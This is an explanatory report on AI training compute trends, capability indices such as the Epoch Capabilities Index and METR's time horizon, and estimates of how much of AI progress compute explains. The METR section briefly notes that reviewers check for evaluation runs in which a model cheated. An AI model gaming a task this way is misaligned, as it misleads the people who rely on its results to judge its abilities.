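Training compute grew about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue this pattern, but it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-6 Astra came close to 10²⁷ FLOP a year after GPT-5.

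Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to the return on post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining one. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and keep the same performance. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, lowering the total from $202 million to $22 million. The saving varies by benchmark, and the estimate is based on limited data.

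OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more time and compute, and developers have to build good practice tasks and run many tests first. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

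By one estimate, developers are scaling up post-training tenfold every four months. If that continued, a developer spending $2 million on post-training and $200 million on pretraining would spend $20 million on post-training after four months and $200 million after eight. Another tenfold increase would then raise the total training budget more than fivefold. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start rising again, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

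The prediction seems to have been right, though GPT-4.5's compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's benchmark method had put it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but in the 2025 analysis, its expected cost was only slightly below Grok 4's roughly $500 million, which would imply several times as much compute. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra exceeds both figures.

In principle, Epoch AI's totals include this later training. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes the database's totals as covering pretraining plus fine-tuning. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips typically perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can record more FLOP with the same chips and time. Epoch AI also raises the unsettled question of whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its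 training data.

### Experiments and use

Developers use most of their compute for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. In 2025 the company used about half its compute for research and development, including experiments and final training runs, and about half for inference for its users.

Other companies divide their compute spending differently. According to figures Epoch AI collected, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so research and training made up 60% of the total. The share was higher at two Chinese developers, at 79% for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% for Z.ai in the first half. The Chinese figures come from documents filed for stock-market listings, while Anthropic's come from press reports and are less certain.

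A developer can spend more on research even as the compute used for its final training runs stays flat or falls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It also thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, up about 17-fold in two years. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, 1.7 million H100s would perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. They could complete a training run as large as GPT-6 Astra's in about 16 days, or in about a month if half of them were serving users. OpenAI apparently had the chips for a much larger run and chose to use them for other work.

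### Limits on further growth

Run length is likely to stop growing first. Developers largely fix a model's methods and chips when the run begins, so a very long run finishes with outdated ones. Suppose a run has to end on a set date and lasts T years, while methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate r. Starting earlier adds training time but means using worse methods and chips, so the effective compute is proportional to:

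T × e^(−rT)

The best length for a training run is 1/r years, where r is the combined annual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold. Then r = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months. On the trend since 2020, leading runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

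Developers could compensate by using more chips at once. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) measures that capacity in GPT-4-scale runs per month. At 20 such runs a month, the largest site in December 2025 could have completed a run of GPT-6 Astra's size in a little over two months.

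Chip supply will take longer to limit the growth of training compute. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. OpenAI has quadrupled its compute each year by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the total at the end of 2025, so they have room to expand. But if two companies with a combined 20% share quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than chip production.

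Production of some chips is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, with twice the computing power. In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. User demand is also growing, and the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

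Money doesn't yet limit individual training runs. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 total. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, training GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $940 million, or 2% of that budget. Developers can also borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a programme of data centres and chips that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at $105 billion a year by August 2026.

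For the industry as a whole, cost is a more serious constraint. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that this spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, sustaining fourfold growth in training compute would require capital investment to more than double every year, even as chips improve. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

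In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by electric power and then by chip manufacturing. To reach that size by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, twice the pace at which the largest known runs have grown since Grok 4.

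## Measures of capability over time

Comparing the growth of models with their progress requires a measure of capability that works across many years. Single benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, stop being useful much sooner. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that models score close to the maximum on most benchmarks within years or even months of the benchmark's release. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning. The paper also gives an example of a test that is too hard to separate weaker models. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

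Guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Scores between these limits are hard to compare because steady improvement looks fastest in the middle of the range.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined many benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

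score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The scale needs a fixed point, because adding the same number to every C and every D changes none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The table shows the scores the formula predicts for both models on WinoGrande and on an invented benchmark with a higher difficulty and a steeper slope.

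| Benchmark | D | α | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 93% |
| Invented benchmark | 2.5 | 4 | 3% | 65% |

The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 percentage points on one test and 62 on the other. The formula also shows why benchmark scores approach the maximum so quickly. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on average, and at that rate their score on the hypothetical benchmark would rise from 10% to 90% in two years.

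Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a program estimates them. It starts with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty for every benchmark, then adjusts all the numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible pairs had no score. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

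The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. This matters for any comparison with compute, because the capability scores don't already assume the relationship that the comparison is meant to test. (Ho and colleagues also used the scores to estimate algorithmic progress.)

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If the 130 is for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one unit in the 2025 paper equals about 24 ECI points. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 doesn't indicate 15% more capability than a score of 130.

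In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, as Álvarez and Barry (2026) describe in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The earlier method found the single set of values that fitted best. The Bayesian method gives each model a range of possible values with probabilities, so Epoch AI can estimate the chance that one model is more capable than another. It puts the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. Among models stronger than GPT-4, the change moved scores by only about one point on average.

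The new method's S-shaped curve never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch AI has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower number before the formula can use it. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on which number Epoch AI picks.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model usually finishes several times faster than people do. The time horizon differs from the horizon length in Cotra's forecast, which is how long feedback takes to arrive, though one may offer a test of the other.

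The tasks come from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of short tasks that METR added. In the original version, they took humans between one second and 16 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. Each has to be a single coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can count as a long task if each repair exposes another fault.

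METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts don't distort much. The professionals have never seen the project, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the code.

The model then attempts each task several times, six in METR's current procedure. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR fits a curve to the results:

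chance of success = σ(β(log H − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, H is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model has a 50% chance of success. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR can measure difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI has to infer it from models' scores.

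A model with a time horizon of two hours can have better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Added by METR | 50% time horizon |
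|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The values in the table imply a doubling time of a little under four months between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6.

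The estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon is uncertain because the task set had almost no tasks hard enough for the model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o3 would be about six and a half months at the low end of that interval and about two months at the high end. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March this seemed much too conservative to her.

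The figures for how long tasks take people are least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, only 5 of its 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the others had estimates. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Errors in the human completion times may affect the trend less than they affect individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, treating human times as uncertain rather than exact and counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. Counting the failures raised time horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The check did not test whether METR's better testers tended to get the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they should and bias the doubling time.

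*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

### The change of pace in 2024

Ho and colleagues tested whether the progress of leading models had changed pace by fitting a line whose slope could change once, at whichever date best fit the data. The slope changed in April 2024, from 0.352 units of capability a year to 0.689, which is 1.95 times as fast.

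This result is weak evidence by itself. Ho and colleagues had tested the method on invented data, and it usually detected a sudden doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But it also showed an acceleration in 38% of cases on average when progress was steady, and in up to 54% when the data were noisiest or covered less favourable periods. They had also decided to count only a doubling or more as a detection, and 1.95 is just below that threshold.

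Other measurements make it more likely that the acceleration is real. If the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from seven months to four, that would be a 1.75-fold acceleration at around the same time. Epoch AI later extended the ECI back to December 2021 and found that leading models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, which it dated to October 2024.

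In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Denain and Barry tested the change in another way. They used the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, they fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the record, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time, and checked how well each predicted the following six months.

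For the first three, the best prediction came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line did best. Models get only five attempts there and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to see.

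Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard uses the same division. It shows that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 6-point rate is for a type of model rather than a period, which is why it is lower than the rate of 8 points a year from before April 2024.

Growth in model size and training compute did not speed up at that time. Leading models had probably become smaller by the end of 2024, and the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year, as they had since 2020. If training compute were the only cause of progress, a tenfold increase would have added about 9 ECI points at the slower pace of progress and 20 at the faster one, so no fixed number of points per tenfold increase fits both periods. The mismatch is even larger for the best-performing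 models, because their training compute grew much more slowly.

Developers did change how they used their compute in 2024. They shifted towards reinforcement learning and towards longer reasoning before each answer within a few months of each other, so the two effects can't be separated in the capability record. If the April date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, since the first of them came out five months later. But that date comes from a line fitted to very few leading models, and it could easily be a few months too early.

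### Faster improvement at Anthropic

The pace may have increased again in late 2025. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where they examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Almost all of that earlier period came after the 2024 acceleration, so this would be a second one.

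METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

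METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more at the start. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

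Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that doubling the pace of overall progress requires more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress. She estimates that if training compute, the other factor in effective compute, doesn't speed up, algorithmic efficiency would need to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

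Public scores are compatible with faster progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra and above the trend for reasoning models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the record rose by about 19 points a year between the two. Epoch AI cautions that Fable 5.2 is a single data point, and a rate calculated from two record-setting models is sensitive to both scores.

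### Capability has no natural unit

All these comparisons of speed depend on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available scale measures capability in true units. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. For example, someone who gets six questions out of ten right isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. Elo ratings, which chess players use, have a clear meaning, but only as a chance of beating an opponent. On the ECI, as with IQ, the size of each step comes from the assumptions of the statistical model.

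The pace of progress on METR's measure depends on the scale, even though human hours are a real unit. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, progress is constant on a logarithmic scale, but on a scale of hours each doubling adds twice as much as the one before. Someone could equally choose a scale that gives more weight to the differences between early models, which would keep the models in the same order but make the bend of 2024 shallower or remove it.

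The choice of scale can explain a gradual change more easily than a sudden one, because stretching a scale smoothly turns a straight line into a curve but doesn't create a sharp corner at one date. The data are too sparse to show whether the change in 2024 was sharp. Denain and Barry found that several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as two straight lines. The evidence that progress sped up on the scales researchers commonly use is therefore stronger than the evidence that it "doubled" regardless of scale.

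Lewis also doubts that agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon is strong evidence. Researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind, so both measures could be distorted in the same way. Their subject matter does overlap heavily, since both draw on programming and other work with answers that a computer can check.

### One number for uneven skills

A single score also hides large differences between skills. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had an overall ECI of 166. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) gave it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's two skill scores equals about five months of progress.

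Ho and colleagues had seen a similar pattern a year earlier. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability, and they did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, also of Epoch AI, who found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to general capability, and he named the other "Claudiness" because Claude models tend to be strong at coding and weaker at mathematics and vision.

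In defence of a single number, it predicts results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. It also predicted METR's time horizons, which aren't part of the index, through this formula:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For o3, with a capability score of 2.51, the formula gives a time horizon of 108 minutes, and METR had measured about 110. Across models, the formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

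*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) measures capability on four separate scales instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. It also places groups of people on these scales for comparison. By summer 2026, models had passed all the human groups in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They had only just reached the level of skilled generalists in agentic work, and were still behind human experts in fluid intelligence.

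METR's time horizon depends on the type of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects the time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

### Benchmark scores and real work

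Models can also do well on benchmarks and poorly in a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, which included the two models with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so the training methods behind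 the recent gains may have helped much less with work like this.

Models could perform poorly at real work and still improve at it as fast as they do on benchmarks, if real tasks were harder by a constant factor. They would then reach each level of performance later. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one.

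Those ratios compare different kinds of tasks, and the extrapolation goes well beyond the task lengths METR could measure reliably. Four months is also a short period for estimating a growth rate. But if the slower growth continues, the acceleration in the ECI and in METR's time horizon will apply mainly to tasks a computer can check, and progress in other work may have stayed closer to the steady growth in training compute.

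## Statistical estimates of how much compute explains

Training compute and capability scores have both risen for years, but developers' data and methods have improved over the same period. A leading model from 2025 usually had more training compute than one from 2023, but it also had a better design, cleaner data and more post-training, and its higher score reflects all of these.

Suppose each year's best model used exactly five times the training compute of the previous year's, and capability rose by 0.55 units a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. The data would fit equally well whether compute explained all of that rise, half of it or none. Researchers could tell these explanations apart only by using models that depart from the trend, such as a recent model trained with little compute or an old one trained with a lot. Such models are scarce, and their developers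 had reasons for using an unusual amount of compute.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

In 2024 Ho and colleagues made the first large estimate for language models. They collected results for more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, on three standard test texts: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. About 230 came with a date, a parameter count and the amount of training text. They used at most three models from any one paper so that near-copies wouldn't dominate.

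They took DeepMind's loss formula and let parameters and data become more productive over time:

L = A/(N × e^(pY))^α + B/(D × e^(qY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. The formula leaves out E, the lowest possible loss, because the results were too noisy to estimate it from. It also can't show whether a token became more useful because of a better algorithm or better text.

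The researchers tried about 90 variants, checking each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. In their preferred variant, the training compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 6.1 months. The median across variants is 7.5 months, close to their main result of eight months.

Halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023 amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Training compute grew about a millionfold in those years, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 58% of that growth.

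The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. The figure is also based on improvements helping small and large models equally, an assumption that later experiments have tested.

A second calculation compares pairs of models. It replaces the older model's parameters, data and efficiency with the newer one's, one factor at a time and in every possible order, then averages the improvement from each. By this method, scale accounts for 60–95% of the gains, including about 76% between a 2012 network and GPT-3 and about 93% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress, so they think the share rose because developers started spending much more on compute around 2018.

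Older designs would need an estimated 9.6 times as much compute (90% interval: 4.3 to 34.5) to match the transformer's performance. That gain is equivalent to nearly two years of average algorithmic progress.

### Using Llama models to isolate compute

A different team, again led by Anson Ho, tried to avoid the overlap between compute and methods in its 2025 paper on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used this formula:

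C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute in FLOP. The slope k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the model's methods and data.

Developers often train models of several sizes with the same recipe. Within such a family b stays fixed, so k is the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families, each with four models from Meta. The slopes were 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168.

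At the average slope, ten times the training compute adds 0.39 units of capability. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above GPT-4, so matching it with GPT-4's methods would take about 500 times GPT-4's compute. With the other slopes, the multiple ranges from 190 to 6,300.

With k fixed, the researchers calculated b for leading models, leaving out those they knew to be distilled, and found that b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of about six, or e^(0.297/0.168).

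The yearly gain then divides as follows:

- **Training compute:** 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 units, if compute grows fivefold.
- **Methods and data:** about 0.30 units.
- **Observed total:** 0.55 units (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67).

By this calculation, compute explains about half of the progress. The next table repeats the calculation with other slopes. Ho and colleagues re-estimated b for each slope, and the last column gives their published figures, which they calculated from unrounded values.

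| Source of the slope | k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods and data | Sum | Compute's share of 0.55 | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 35% | 20-fold |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 49% | 6-fold |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 53% | 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 59% | 4-fold |
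| All models together | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 64% | 2.7-fold |

The sums are close to 0.55, but this doesn't confirm the result, because b is defined as whatever capability remains after subtracting k × ln F. If k is too low, b grows faster and offsets the error, so the sum stays close to 0.55 whatever the value of k. In the table, the sum barely changes while compute's share nearly doubles. The evidence for "half" is therefore only as strong as the evidence for k, which comes from twelve models made by one company.

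Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 slope least, but they found no strong reason to drop it. The slope for all models together is probably too high, because newer models tend to have more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute.

Since b includes everything except training compute, it could include training aimed at particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they don't. Capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about eleven weeks of progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

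The share of progress that compute explains also depends on the period. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. If k and the growth in compute stayed the same, compute explains 77% of the earlier progress and 39% of the later progress. The remainder corresponds to a yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, which was 1.6-fold before April 2024 and 12-fold afterwards.

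Training compute grew fivefold a year for the largest training runs, but less than 1.6-fold a year among the best-performing models between early 2023 and September 2025. At the average slope of capability against compute, that slower growth adds at most 0.08 units a year, about 14% of the observed gain. On this estimate, compute explains much less than half of the best models' improvement.

### A much higher share for compute

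Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) reached a very different answer in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and concluded that training compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

One study converted scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It estimated how these log-odds vary with training compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. All of that gain falls between the first and second of the three periods, which suggests that the timing is unreliable.

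The best model in the first period was Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2% after correcting for guessing. The best in the last was GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. The difference is 2.5 in log-odds, and the study divides it like this:

| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Methods specific to the developer | +0.3 |
| Everything specific to the model | −1.3 |

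Compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise, and GPT-4.5 appears to be an inefficient model for its developer. Both results depend on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. OpenAI hasn't said, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate that implies about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is four times Epoch AI's figure for the later GPT-6 Astra and about 60 times Epoch AI's benchmark-based figure for GPT-4.5. With Epoch AI's GPT-4.5 figure and the same slope, compute would contribute 1.5, or 60% of the rise. If GPT-4.5 used as much compute as Grok 4, the contribution would be 2.2, or 88%.

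Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the outside estimates for closed models, and compute was still the largest source of progress at the frontier. Their data exclude ten reasoning models because they couldn't count the compute those models use while answering. Adding these models made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale. If compute explains a high share of progress among models without reasoning, that is compatible with the 77% calculated above for the period before April 2024, and with a much lower share since.

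Across all 809 models, compute explains less of the variation in scores, at 32%. Another 47% is specific to individual models, which may differ in fine-tuning or specialisation even when they come from the same company.

### Developers choose how much compute to use

The 2024 formula treats all models released at the same time as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers have better methods than others and can see this in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use. The quality of methods may therefore be correlated with scale even among models from the same year, which can bias the estimate in either direction.

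If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to the data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. The opposite can happen when a developer with excellent methods uses only the modest amount of data it needs to take the lead, while a rival makes up for weaker methods with far more data. The fit then underestimates the effect of additional data, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

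Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when quality and data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He cautions that these numbers depend on how much variation in quality he assumed.

One comparison suggests that the 2024 study overestimated algorithmic progress. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the method stays the same, but about 0.04 in the study's fit. The study calculates algorithmic progress by dividing the improvement over time by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Taken at face value, this would change a halving time of eight months to six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.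 Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his work. He still thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, partly because different approaches support this conclusion. As a direct example, he notes that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. Comparing that improvement with the effect of compute on other GPT models implies a two- to fivefold gain in efficiency a year.

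Estimating k within model families avoids part of Whitfill's problem, because every model in a family has the same recipe. The problem still affects b, which is estimated from models whose developers chose their own compute.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Algorithmic progress can mean two things, which may happen at different speeds. Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the highest capability that a given amount of compute can reach. Only frontier progress helps explain why the best models keep improving.

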